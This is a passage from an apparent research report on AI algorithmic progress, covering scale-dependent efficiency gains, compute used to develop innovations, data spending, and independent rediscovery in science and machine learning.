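The gap between the Transformer and the LSTM widens because they improve at different rates as training compute grows. With compute T, the Transformer's loss above the minimum falls in proportion to T^−0.093, and the LSTM's in proportion to T^−0.067. To match a Transformer trained with compute T, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to T^(0.093/0.067), or T^1.39. The Transformer's advantage, measured as the ratio of the compute the two need, grows as T^0.39, so each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies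 it by about 2.4. Refinements to the Transformer since 2017 had little effect on its exponent. A version with four components changed back to older ones had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern version's.

The other scale-dependent improvement was a change in how companies divided compute between larger models and more training text. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended spending most of any increase in compute on larger models. With ten times the compute, their rule makes the model 5.4 times as large but uses only 1.9 times as much text. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study found that both should grow at about the same rate, so each would be about 3.2 times as large. Following the older rule wastes more compute as scale increases.

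Extrapolating to the compute levels of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues arrived at a total gain of 3,360-fold:

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute levels | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and text | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All scale-independent changes | 2.6-fold | 12% |

The shares are calculated on a logarithmic scale, so two tenfold improvements would each count for half of a hundredfold gain. On this scale, two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total. The same innovations might have produced a gain of about 20-fold for a model trained with only 10^16 operations.

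The extrapolation is long because the 2023 budgets were tens of thousands of times larger than those of any of these experiments. If the difference between the two exponents is 25% smaller or larger, the total gain could be anywhere from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold, although the two scale-dependent changes account for most of it in either case. The estimate may be too high because researchers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers and very little time on large LSTMs, which may have put the LSTMs at a disadvantage. It could also be too low, because Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant twofold gain from mixtures of experts, which are networks that use only some of their parameters at a time. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which that gain is 7-fold or 20-fold and grows with compute.

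Scale dependence can make algorithms appear to improve when nobody has found anything new. Suppose a company trains the same mixture-of-experts Transformer every year with more compute. Its efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by about 63% a year, but its efficiency relative to an ordinary Transformer stays constant at twofold, as Gundlach and colleagues assume. A forecaster who uses the LSTM as the reference will credit researchers with gains that came from more compute.

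### Two explanations for the pattern

Cunningham and colleagues offer two readings of these results. One is that better algorithms need scale to pay off. In the extreme case, where capabilities eventually stall once compute stops growing, capability is

C = min(A, T) · T

If A is 100 and T is 10, capability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 changes nothing, because T is the smaller number and capability can't exceed T². If T then rises to 100, both the limit and capability rise to 10,000.

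Alternatively, researchers may have found large-scale methods because they expected larger runs, an example of what economists call directed technical change. Researchers with a fixed compute budget couldn't test methods that need ten times as much. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers under a long-term compute limit might instead keep finding ways to make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

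These readings lead to very different forecasts, and we can't tell from the loss curves which one is right. The curves show that the Transformer benefits from scale, but not what researchers would have found if they had spent the same years trying to improve small models.

### What past innovations cost to develop

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett of MIRI collected data on the compute that researchers used to develop 36 pre-training innovations. Each was used in Meta's Llama 3 or in DeepSeek-V3, and some were inherited from earlier versions of those models. Including only methods that companies had adopted excluded the many published ideas that never proved useful. For each innovation, Barnett added up the operations used to train every model in the original paper. He also recorded the speed of the hardware where the paper gave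 enough detail.

Nine of the 36 innovations are techniques for spreading training over many chips. Nobody would need them if training runs fitted on one machine, so they are clear examples of growing compute influencing what researchers work on. It is harder to tell from the list whether the same is true of the Transformer, which is useful on one machine but more useful on thousands.

The compute needed to find a better algorithm varies enormously. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took 4 × 10^19 operations on a single machine with eight chips. The Chinchilla study used about 2,600 times as many. Nine innovations needed almost no compute, mostly because they perform the same mathematics more efficiently and researchers could check them without training a whole model. Some of these still required a lot of hardware. For example, testing PTD-P, a method for dividing a model across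 many chips, took machines with the combined speed of about 480 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

Among innovations that needed significant computation, the number of operations grew 2.5-fold a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.9 to 3.4. Hardware speed grew 2.1-fold a year. Performance per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more.

Training runs grew even faster, by an estimated 4.1-fold a year for notable models, according to the figure Gundlach and colleagues use. At these rates, the experiments behind a typical innovation shrink elevenfold relative to the largest models over five years. This gives limited support to Davidson's argument that laboratories can learn from experiments that use an ever smaller fraction of their compute, because the original papers often omit later tests at larger scale, which companies may run privately.

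Barnett also estimated that about half of the innovations would have been possible under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, and about half under a cap of eight H100 chips. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. If past growth continues, though, the median innovation in 2028 will need about 10^24 operations or the equivalent of 1,000 H100s, and a cap at those levels might have more effect.

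Counting innovations equally hides large differences in their importance. The Transformer accounts for 72% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed. It could have been developed well within the GPT-2 compute cap, which the Chinchilla study would have exceeded. The most valuable innovation on the list was therefore one of those that took the least compute to develop, but most of its value appeared only after companies used far more compute for training runs.

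The published figures also leave out failed experiments and the earlier research that each paper built on. If failures made every project use ten times as much compute, about 40% of the innovations would fit under the GPT-2 cap, instead of about half. Researchers under a cap could also use less compute for their experiments. Barnett didn't study post-training, which is a more serious omission.

### When small experiments are reliable

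Research that uses little compute is useful only if small experiments show what will work in large models. Small experiments can accurately predict how a single recipe will perform. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, a page about one of a family of openly available language models, describes how the developers registered a forecast of the largest model's final loss before training it. The forecast, based on smaller models, was within 0.2% of the actual loss and took 300 times less compute than the training run.

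Small errors in predicting loss matter because many algorithmic improvements change loss only slightly. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen et al., 2025) notes that a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in compute. By the same conversion, Marin's 0.2% error corresponds to a difference of only about 4% in compute. But Marin was predicting the performance of one recipe, and choosing between two is harder because the one that does better in small models may do worse in large ones.

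OpenAI's 2020 rule for dividing compute between model size and training text is an example of small experiments leading to a wrong conclusion. Because of the rule, companies trained several large models on too little text. Later researchers traced much of the error to details that matter most in small models, such as how to count parameters and how gradually to increase the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) at the start of training.

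Optimizers provide a more recent case. Developers of new optimizers had often reported training models up to twice as fast as with AdamW, the standard choice. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives after carefully tuning each one. The best alternatives were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for models with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast for models with 1.2 billion. Many of the larger claims had come from comparisons with a badly tuned AdamW. In one widely used recipe, changing only the learning rate made AdamW twice as fast.

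Qiu and colleagues disagree, and think the small experiments were right about the optimizers but the advantage shrank in larger ones because of poor settings. They derived rules for adjusting each optimizer's settings as models grow, and found that three of the new optimizers stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The advantage quickly disappeared when they used the wrong adjustments. Neither study went much beyond a billion parameters, so they don't show whether the advantage holds for frontier models.

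Training length can also change which method performs best. Wen and colleagues found that the Muon optimizer was best with a moderate amount of text per parameter, but two others overtook it at eight times the Chinchilla amount. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) therefore recommends varying model size and the amount of text per parameter separately, since a short test can mislead even if the small model has the same design as the large one.

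The most optimistic evidence for small experiments comes from Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*. They found that models with only 4 million parameters follow regular scaling laws, but that researchers often miss them because small models are unusually sensitive to their settings. At that size, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came within a small margin of the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million parameters. Lourie and colleagues couldn't reliably estimate a scaling law from 16 settings at each model size, but they obtained an accurate one from 256. Trying that many settings is practical because training a single model with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 65,536 training runs with 4 million.

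Lourie and colleagues tested their approach on a question that had taken the field nearly three years to settle: where to put normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside a network within a stable range. Using models with at most 134 million parameters, they reached the same answer. But they knew the accepted answer in advance, and their extrapolations were ambiguous. The rejected design eventually won if they let each design have its own minimum loss, but not if they assumed that both had the same minimum. Their method also works only when the training data stay the same, so they can't yet use it to identify which data will be best for a large model.

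### If compute stops growing

A freeze in both training and experiment compute would still let laboratories test many new ideas. It would even keep near-frontier experiments from requiring more compute over time, so researchers would no longer have to extrapolate ever further from small tests.

A freeze in compute would also stop the gains that come from using old ideas at larger scale. Using figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, Forethought compares gains in algorithmic efficiency from 2017 to 2025 with and without growth in compute. Efficiency rose 21,400-fold with the actual growth in compute but 155-fold with compute fixed at 10^18 operations, which lengthened the doubling time from about 7 months to about 13. The 155-fold gain depends almost entirely on the Transformer, so a freeze without another discovery of that size could slow progress much more.

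The effect on r is also large. Cunningham and colleagues summarize Gundlach and colleagues' results as growth of 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale and 1.5-fold at small scale. If research effort triples every year, r is about 0.8 at frontier scale and 0.4 at small scale. A forecast for a world with fixed compute should probably use a value below 0.8, though not necessarily as low as 0.4, because companies would still have far more compute than those small models used.

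New ideas might also be harder to recognize if runs stopped growing. Forethought argues that growing compute makes scale-dependent improvements more obvious. A badly built Transformer would easily beat an LSTM at today's scale, but might look like a failure in a small experiment. If scale were fixed, researchers would need better judgment to spot such ideas.

Forethought thinks scale dependence could either lower or raise a forecast of progress at fixed compute. Past gains at a fixed scale were smaller than they seemed, which is a reason to expect less progress. But each new level of compute may make a different set of algorithms useful, and researchers may have explored only a small part of the set available at today's level. The historical record is little help in estimating how much remains to be found, because it comes from years when the leading laboratories expected their next training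 run to be larger than the last.

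## Where does data fit among the inputs?

The law of motion includes experiment compute and research labor but has no term for data. Yet every training run needs data, and laboratories now pay large sums for it. Data is an input to training, like compute, but researchers, contractors and chips first have to produce much of it.

The standard description of data as a training input is the formula from DeepMind's Chinchilla study, which Ho and colleagues adapted to measure algorithmic progress:

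error = k + a/N^α + b/D^β

The constant k never disappears, since nobody can predict every next word a person will write. The term a/N^α is the error added by having too few parameters (N), and b/D^β is the error added by having too little training text (D). The exponents α and β determine how quickly these two terms shrink as N and D grow. Both are close to 0.3, so ten times as much text halves b/D^β and leaves the other terms unchanged.

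Because the terms are added together, a larger model can't fully make up for missing text. Suppose the second and third terms are each 0.1, so the model's error is 0.2 above the minimum. With a hundred times the compute, a company could make both the model and the dataset ten times as large, which would reduce the 0.2 to 0.1. If it had no more text and spent all the compute on a larger model, the 0.2 would fall only to 0.125. No model of any size trained on the original text could get below 0.1.

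The formula measures text by volume, but a model learns more from a page of a good textbook than from a page of spam. A better dataset has the same effect as a larger D, so the model needs less compute to reach a given error. Forecasters who can't see what a company trained on will record the reduction in compute as a rise in algorithmic efficiency, A.

Making data better takes labor and compute. To filter web pages, engineers may train a classifier to predict which pages will improve a model, then run it over billions of them. Generating synthetic text also takes compute. Other data comes from experts who write and grade answers. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters advertise that rate for civil rights attorneys. Companies also buy reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated workplaces or websites where a model practices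 tasks and receives a score. The engineers' work counts as research labor, L, but forecasters' data usually omits the attorneys' hours.

### Millidge's argument

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that forecasters should separate data from algorithms. He says few purely algorithmic changes in recent years had a large effect. The main exceptions were reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and an intermediate stage of training on selected material, and both depend heavily on data.

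Millidge's main example compares Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 with Alibaba's Qwen3 from 2025. He considers their designs and training methods practically identical, yet Qwen3 is far more capable. Llama 2 learned mostly from lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3 trained on a great deal of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions that resemble the benchmarks. He compares Llama 2 to an untutored child and Qwen3 to one whose parents have prepared them for the exam since birth. He also cites Microsoft's Phi models as evidence that models have improved at a fixed size and amount of compute. Finally, he points to the roughly $1 billion in yearly revenue that Scale AI and Surge AI each earned from supplying data.

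Millidge says he is arguing from experience and has no detailed evidence. The Qwen3 comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of better data. Qwen3's dataset was larger as well as better, and training a model of a given size on more text takes proportionally more compute, so some of the improvement came from scale.

Ho and colleagues' results seem to support him. Their central estimates imply that data efficiency doubled about every nine months, while parameter efficiency took about twelve years to double. By these estimates, almost all of the progress let models do more with a given amount of text. But neither rate is statistically significant on its own. When the fitted rate for data is higher, the rate for parameters is lower, so the total rate of progress is much better established than the split between data and parameters.

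Ho and colleagues can't distinguish better text from algorithms that learn more from the same text, so even a reliable split would leave the effect of a data shortage unclear. A fixed supply of text lasts longer if algorithms learn more from each page, but if the pages themselves improved, progress depends on finding or making still better ones. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found that algorithmic gains in image recognition had mostly saved compute instead of data. Researchers in that field often trained on the same standard photographs, which may have left less room for better data to contribute.

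The choice of test also affects how much progress is attributed to data. *I don't think it helps support the idea that it's data*, a comment on Gundlach and colleagues' paper, points out that better data may barely improve scores at predicting text, the measure behind Ho and colleagues' estimate, but greatly improve performance on practical tasks. Data could then explain little of the 22,000-fold gain up to 2023 and much more of the recent gains on the ECI.

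### Changing only the dataset

Millidge proposed a direct test, which is to train old and new designs on old and new datasets with the same compute and see which change matters more. Patel and Han published such an experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026). They took openly published training recipes from 2019 to 2025, from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and public datasets from the same years, from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. They trained models with combinations of recipe and dataset and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

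At Patel and Han's largest scale, the newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and the newer recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7. They conclude that the two improvements are mostly independent, which would make the combined gain about 44-fold. But the yearly rate they report for both changes together, 1.57-fold, compounds to only 15-fold over six years, so the savings must overlap. Taking the separate gains at face value, data accounts for 92% of the combined gain (on a logarithmic scale) if it is counted first, and 52% if the recipe is counted first.

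The experiment also leaves out the largest algorithmic change that Gundlach and colleagues found, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, because the comparison starts with GPT-2, which was already a Transformer. The models used at most 10^19 operations, about a thousandth of a typical large budget in 2023, and the result could change in either direction at larger scale. Many recipe changes mainly keep very large training runs stable, which small models don't need. Filtering probably helps small models most, because they have little capacity to waste on poor text. A large model trained on a heavily filtered dataset would have to repeat it many times, and Patel and Han think a larger dataset of lower average quality would then work better.

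An earlier study at larger scale, by Li and colleagues in 2024, found smaller differences between most datasets. According to Gundlach and colleagues, it used 10^20 to 10^22 operations, and most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency. The exception was the study's own filtered dataset, which had a claimed tenfold gain.

These experiments make it likely that better data produced a large part of the progress in pre-training since 2019, at least for small models. They can't establish its share at the frontier, where companies also use synthetic and expert-written data that neither study tested. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, thinks most of the gains came from data. He notes that models improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute, and that improvement is hard to attribute to scale-dependent algorithms. But he isn't sure this explanation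 fits the measured rates of progress, since some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress.

### What this would do to estimates of r

If A rises partly because companies buy better data, dividing A's growth by the growth of research effort overstates how much researchers and experiments contribute. If purchased data produced half of A's growth, Ho and Whitfill's estimate of r for OpenAI would fall from 0.96 to 0.48. Doubling research effort would then eventually make algorithms 1.4 times as efficient, rather than nearly twice as efficient.

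This correction applies only to data that comes from outside the research effort. The datasets Patel and Han compared are mostly different selections from the same public crawl of the web. Researchers produced them by testing filters, which is the kind of work the law of motion describes, so the gains from them belong in A. But these gains may not continue. Cunningham and colleagues say filtering appears to be a one-time boost, and Patel and Han note that the gains from curating a fixed stock of text are limited.

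A forecaster could also treat purchased data as a third research input, weighted by its share of spending. If that share is 20% and data purchases grow as fast as total effort, r stays at 0.96 but now measures the return to raising all three inputs together. Researchers' weight falls from 0.33 to 0.26, and the return to researchers alone falls from 0.32 to 0.25. AI systems that replaced only researchers would then speed up progress less than earlier estimates imply.

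### What laboratories spend on data

No laboratory publishes its data budget, so the best evidence comes from press reports and data suppliers' revenue. Epoch AI cites a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on reinforcement learning environments over the following year. That is about a quarter of the $4.1 billion that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic spent on research and development compute in 2025.

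Scale AI, once one of the largest data suppliers, had revenue above $1.4 billion in 2024, according to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*. Mercor, which recruits professionals to write and grade training material, has since grown quickly. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in The Information, puts Mercor's revenue for the first half of 2026 at $614 million, more than in all of 2025. About 91% of that came from AI model developers. Around two-thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to its contractors, so spending on this data is largely spending on labor.

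| Spending or revenue | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Scale AI, revenue | Over $1.4 billion | 2024 |
| Anthropic, environments (under discussion) | Over $1 billion | Year from September 2025 |
| Mercor, revenue | $614 million | First half of 2026 |
| Anthropic, research and development compute | $4.1 billion | 2025 |

Millidge guessed that spending on data was growing about as fast as spending on compute, from a much lower base. Mercor's annualized revenue doubled between the start of the year and June, to $2 billion, and the company expected $2.8 billion by December. This roughly fits the three- to fourfold yearly growth in compute spending that Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports for OpenAI and Anthropic. But a supplier can grow by taking business from rivals, so Mercor's growth may overstate the market's.

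Estimates for China are harder to reconcile. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites Forbes as reporting that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labeling companies. *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, puts the country's core budget for advanced data at no more than 2 billion yuan, or about $300 million. The two figures probably cover different kinds of data.

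Spending is also a poor measure of how much useful data a laboratory gets. Huxiu describes a 5-million-yuan order that passed through several layers of subcontractors, leaving the workers with 1.5 to 3 yuan per item. Experts had carefully prepared the first 5%, and the rest was filler. Laboratories now train models with and without a supplier's data to see whether it helps, and blacklist suppliers whose data doesn't. Some suppliers sell reworded questions from the same sources as popular benchmarks. Training on these raises a model's scores, and therefore measured A, without making the model much more useful.

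### Can AI systems expand the supply?

If data limits progress, it matters whether AI systems can produce more of it. One method is to have a model rephrase existing text. The online comment *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* lists rephrasing among the techniques used to build an openly available model, whose developers found that it worked better than repeating the original text. Rephrasing adds variety but not necessarily new facts, and Patel and Han consider it an open question how far synthetic data can extend a dataset.

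Environments look easier to automate. According to SemiAnalysis, building them involves a lot of routine programming, such as copying existing websites, and laboratories have outsourced this work because it is slow. Coding agents can increasingly do it. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the supply of post-training data may therefore respond more readily to spending than the supply of web text. Patel and Han credit Ryan Greenblatt with the point that filtering may also suit automated researchers, because they can test each filter by training a model on the data it keeps.

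Automation is harder where a program can't check the answer, as in much legal or medical work, so laboratories still pay experts to judge the results. Millidge thinks covering every human skill this way would be extremely slow and expensive. He takes the need for so much expert data as a sign that current models lack an essential ability to learn. *GATE* leaves data requirements out of its equations but describes them as a useful extension, because a data shortage could slow automation before AI reaches human-level performance.

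### Data that comes from use

Some valuable data is a by-product of ordinary work. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) describes the founder of a profitable AI application who asked a friend at DeepSeek for technical advice. The friend suggested selling the application's user data instead. Records of users' actions sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan each (about $150 to $440), and a complete record of a work task can sell for about 10,000 yuan.

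In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) build an economic model around this kind of data. Performing a task generates data that makes machines more productive at that task. Firms automate the task once machines can do it more cheaply than people. Output then grows, which generates more data. Unlike the Jones model, theirs has no researchers. Machines improve because people and firms use them, so hiring more scientists would not speed up progress in the model.

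Whether every task is eventually automated depends partly on how easily tasks can substitute for one another. If production requires some of every task, tasks with little data continue to be performed and slowly generate more. If tasks are close substitutes, production can concentrate on those that already have plenty of data, and people may keep doing the rest indefinitely. Data from one task can also help with another, as experience with contracts might help with insurance claims. If chains of such spillovers connect all tasks, all of them are eventually automated, even if they are close substitutes.

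Full automation still takes a long time in this model if the stock of machines is fixed. The share of tasks that people perform falls as a power of time, so each halving takes longer than the last. If the share fell in proportion to 1/t, for example, and stood at 10% after ten years, it would take another ten years to reach 5% and twenty more to reach 2.5%. If the economy also invests its output in more machines, the model instead predicts explosive growth.

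Progress can be very uneven. Farboodi and colleagues describe a core of closely related tasks that automate quickly because data from each improves the others, while the rest of the economy automates later, as data spreads. AI research could well belong to such a core, since laboratories can record the work of their own coding agents and check much of it automatically. They would then have plenty of data for improving AI systems that do research long before they had enough to automate most other jobs.

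## Does independent rediscovery show that ideas arrive when inputs allow?

Estimates of r assume that research effort causes progress, but the two usually rise together, so growth figures alone are a poor test of that assumption. Multiple discovery, in which people or groups independently find the same idea, offers a different kind of evidence. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both developed calculus. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed telephone designs with the US patent office on the same day in 1876. Without Bell, the telephone would probably still have arrived at about the same time. If so, conditions the two men shared, such as the available knowledge of electricity, explain the date better than either man's talent.

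The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas made this argument in 1922 with a list of about 150 discoveries and inventions that each had more than one claimant. At least six people claimed to have invented the electric railroad. Kelly (2010) quotes Ogburn and Thomas asking, "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?"

Robert Merton, another sociologist, went further in 1961 by proposing that all discoveries are multiples in principle, even those that seem to have had a single finder, according to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a University of Turku blog post. One of his examples was Henry Cavendish, many of whose discoveries remained unknown after his death until other scientists made them again. Merton (1963) still allows for genius in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, where he describes a genius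 as someone whose discoveries a considerable number of lesser scientists would eventually have made between them. Forecasters assume something similar when they measure research labor as a single quantity, L, though Merton doesn't say how many ordinary scientists equal one genius.

Merton also warned that discoveries are inevitable only under certain conditions, which nobody has properly identified. Historians know who solved a problem but rarely how many others tried and failed. Suppose twenty teams each have an independent one-in-ten chance of solving a problem. On average two will succeed, and there is an 88% chance that at least one will. If a funder keeps only one team to avoid duplication, that chance falls to 10%.

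### Simonton's chance model

In the late 1970s the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton developed a statistical model of this process. Many people look for an idea, and each has a small chance of finding it. If an idea has μ (mu) finders on average, the actual number of finders, k, follows a Poisson distribution:

probability of k finders = e^(−μ) · μ^k / k!

When ideas have an average of one finder each (μ = 1), the probability that an idea has no finders is e^(−1), or 37%. The probability of exactly one finder is also 37%, and the remaining 26% of ideas have two or more. More than a third of ideas therefore go unfound by chance alone.

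| Average number of finders, μ | No finder | One finder | Two or more | Two or more, as a share of known ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 94% | 6% | 0.2% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 30% | 9% | 23% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% |
| 2 | 14% | 27% | 59% | 69% |

Historians can estimate μ from the ideas that were found, even though they can't count the ones that nobody found. Merton's 1961 list had 179 discoveries with two finders and 51 with three. In the model, the ratio of triples to doubles is μ/3, so μ is about 0.85. Simonton saw values near 1 as evidence that chance plays a large part in discovery. If historical conditions made discoveries inevitable, μ would be much higher and discoveries with one finder would be rare.

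More research effort should raise μ. If doubling the number of searchers raises μ from 1 to 2, the share of ideas that nobody finds falls from 37% to 14%, and multiples become much more common. But the number of known ideas rises by only 37%, because many of the additional finds are repeats. An extra find adds to the stock of known ideas only if nobody else has made it, so in this model the elasticity of discoveries with respect to effort equals the share of known ideas that have exactly one finder. That share is 0.58 when μ is 1 and 0.31 when μ is 2. This equality also holds when some ideas are easier to find than others.

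Frequent rediscovery is therefore some evidence against the view that larger budgets will bring much faster progress. It suggests that losing or adding one researcher would have little effect on how many ideas a field discovers. This is one source of the duplication penalty, λ. However, the model assumes a fixed pool of ideas, whereas discoveries in a real field also open up new problems.

### How often it happens

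A list of independent rediscoveries shows that they occur but not how common they are, because nobody compiled a matching list of discoveries made only once. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several attempts to measure the rate. The cleanest data come from structural biology, where researchers deposit finished models of proteins in a shared data bank before they publish. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein used these deposits to identify teams that had completed the same work, including teams whose rivals published first. About 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent discoverer. A 1966 survey of scientists implies a similar rate of about 2.5% per project.

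Michaël Bikard looked for "idea twins", which are pairs of papers that later authors repeatedly cite together inside the same parentheses. He found 10,927 pairs in a database of 29.3 million biomedical papers. His method can only detect pairs in which each paper has at least five citations, and it needs the full text of several papers that cite both, so Clancy considers the collection more useful for studying twins than for estimating how common they are.

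More important ideas tend to have more discoverers. In Hill and Stein's data, papers on proteins with several discoverers received 26 citations over five years, compared with 17 for the rest. *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, by Brian Potter, covers only famous inventions, about 190 of them from 1800 to 1970. In 72 cases, or 38%, more than one inventor succeeded or came close. Including serious failed attempts and workable written proposals raises the number to 105. In Simonton's model, 38% corresponds to a μ of about 0.9, close to the value from Merton's list, while the 2.9% for proteins corresponds to about 0.06. Even Potter's broader count is much too low to support Lemley's claim in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that two or more teams invent almost all significant new technologies at nearly the same time.

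Clancy also calculates what might happen if a discoverer gave up. If everyone else together has a 2% to 3% chance of finding the idea each year, the chance that nobody finds it within 20 years is 54% to 67%. For an important idea with a 10% yearly chance, that chance is 12%. He concludes that science has plenty of backup discoverers for its main lines but few for the details. The ideas most at risk of being missed are those whose importance becomes clear only afterward, since few people are looking for them.

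Potter found no clear trend in multiple invention between 1800 and 1970, and multiple successes may even have become rarer in the twentieth century. If more research effort raises μ, multiple invention should have become much more common as the number of inventors grew. Perhaps the number of problems grew too, or news traveled faster and rivals gave up sooner. Either explanation could reconcile Potter's result with a link between effort and discovery, but then the rate of rediscovery would be a poor measure of that link.

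### Six cases from machine learning

Backpropagation is the standard method for calculating how each parameter of a neural network should change during training. Seppo Linnainmaa described the algorithm behind it in a 1970 master's thesis in Helsinki, without applying it to neural networks. Paul Werbos described it in his 1974 doctoral thesis at Harvard and later applied it to neural networks. David Parker and Yann LeCun each published a version in 1985, and *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986), by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams, made the method famous. Several of them seem to have worked independently, since few researchers knew of the early theses. The mathematics was old, but by the mid-1980s computers had become much cheaper and interest in neural networks had revived. Compute helps explain why the idea caught on in 1986, but not why Linnainmaa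 had it in 1970.

Variational autoencoders provide a much closer pair. These networks learn to describe data with a small set of random variables, from which they can generate new examples. Diederik Kingma and Max Welling, in Amsterdam, posted *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* on December 20, 2013. Less than four weeks later, Danilo Rezende, Shakir Mohamed and Daan Wierstra of DeepMind posted *Stochastic Backpropagation and Approximate Inference in Deep Generative Models*. Kingma and Welling later added a note that the other group had worked independently, and the short gap supports this. Scarce compute doesn't explain the date, because the Amsterdam experiments ran on an ordinary processor. The DeepMind paper relied partly on mathematical results from 1958 and 1964. But both groups could also use methods for fitting large probabilistic models to small random batches of data, which other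 researchers had published only in the preceding few years.

The groups behind highway and residual networks had more opportunity to learn from each other. In May 2015 Rupesh Srivastava, Klaus Greff and Jürgen Schmidhuber posted *Highway Networks*, a design in which information can bypass layers through adjustable gates. In December Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft posted *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, in which the bypass has no gate and is always open. The Microsoft group describes the earlier work as concurrent, but they cite it and had seven months to read it. Both groups were working on a problem that had recently become urgent. Faster chips and better training methods allowed networks with dozens of layers, but beyond a certain depth, adding layers made the networks worse.

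Diffusion models generate images by learning to remove noise in many small steps. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues proposed them in 2015, borrowing from the physics of systems out of equilibrium. In 2019 Yang Song and Stefano Ermon used statistics to develop a score-based method, which trains a network to estimate how to change a noisy image to make it more probable. A year later, Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel showed that the two approaches lead to closely related training objectives, and produced images that rivaled those from the best existing methods. By then researchers had more compute and better network designs for images. Whether this counts as one idea found twice depends on how broadly one defines the idea, and few people in 2015 would have recognized the two approaches as the same.

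The reasoning models of 2024 and 2025 are the most recent case. In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. In the same week of January 2025, the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot published their methods for building such models in *DeepSeek-R1* and *Kimi k1.5*. Both had found that they could train a strong model by rewarding correct final answers, without elaborate systems for searching through possible steps or grading each one. In DeepSeek's main experiment, this training raised a model's score on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%.

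DeepSeek and Moonshot may have worked independently of each other, but not of OpenAI. OpenAI had hidden most of o1's reasoning, but it had announced that reinforcement learning worked and that more of it gave better results, so rivals knew which method to try. OpenAI later said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. The new input was probably a base model good enough to solve some hard problems unaided, because reinforcement learning needs a few successes to reward.

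The Transformer is the case most favorable to the insight-driven view. Eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced it in *Attention Is All You Need* in June 2017, and there is no well-known independent rediscovery of it. A month earlier, Jonas Gehring and colleagues at Facebook had posted a translation model that also avoided the word-by-word processing of LSTMs, which makes poor use of parallel chips. Hardware had helped create the problem both teams faced, but Facebook's team solved it with convolutions, a technique from image recognition. Only Google's solution became the basis of later language models, and it accounts for most of the efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed. Merton might answer that someone else would have found the Transformer if Google hadn't published it. That is plausible, but publication ended the search, so nobody knows how long it would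 have taken.

### Independent of whom?

In most of these cases, the discoverers had read the same papers. Two groups that know the latest result and notice the same gap in it may fill it at the same time, even if the result depended on one unusual person. Simultaneous discovery then shows that the last step was easy, but not that the earlier steps were.

Wars have provided a rough test of how much it matters that scientists read the same research. Clancy describes research on the First World War, when journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late and the share of citations that went to enemy papers fell 85% below its prewar level. The titles of the two sides' papers became less alike in every year of the war, which suggests that the knowledge and equipment of 1914 did not determine the next discoveries. Different military needs may explain some of this, but American and Soviet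 mathematics also diverged over decades of partial isolation during the Cold War. Around 1990, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague for help with a problem he had been stuck on for 20 years, and learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems.

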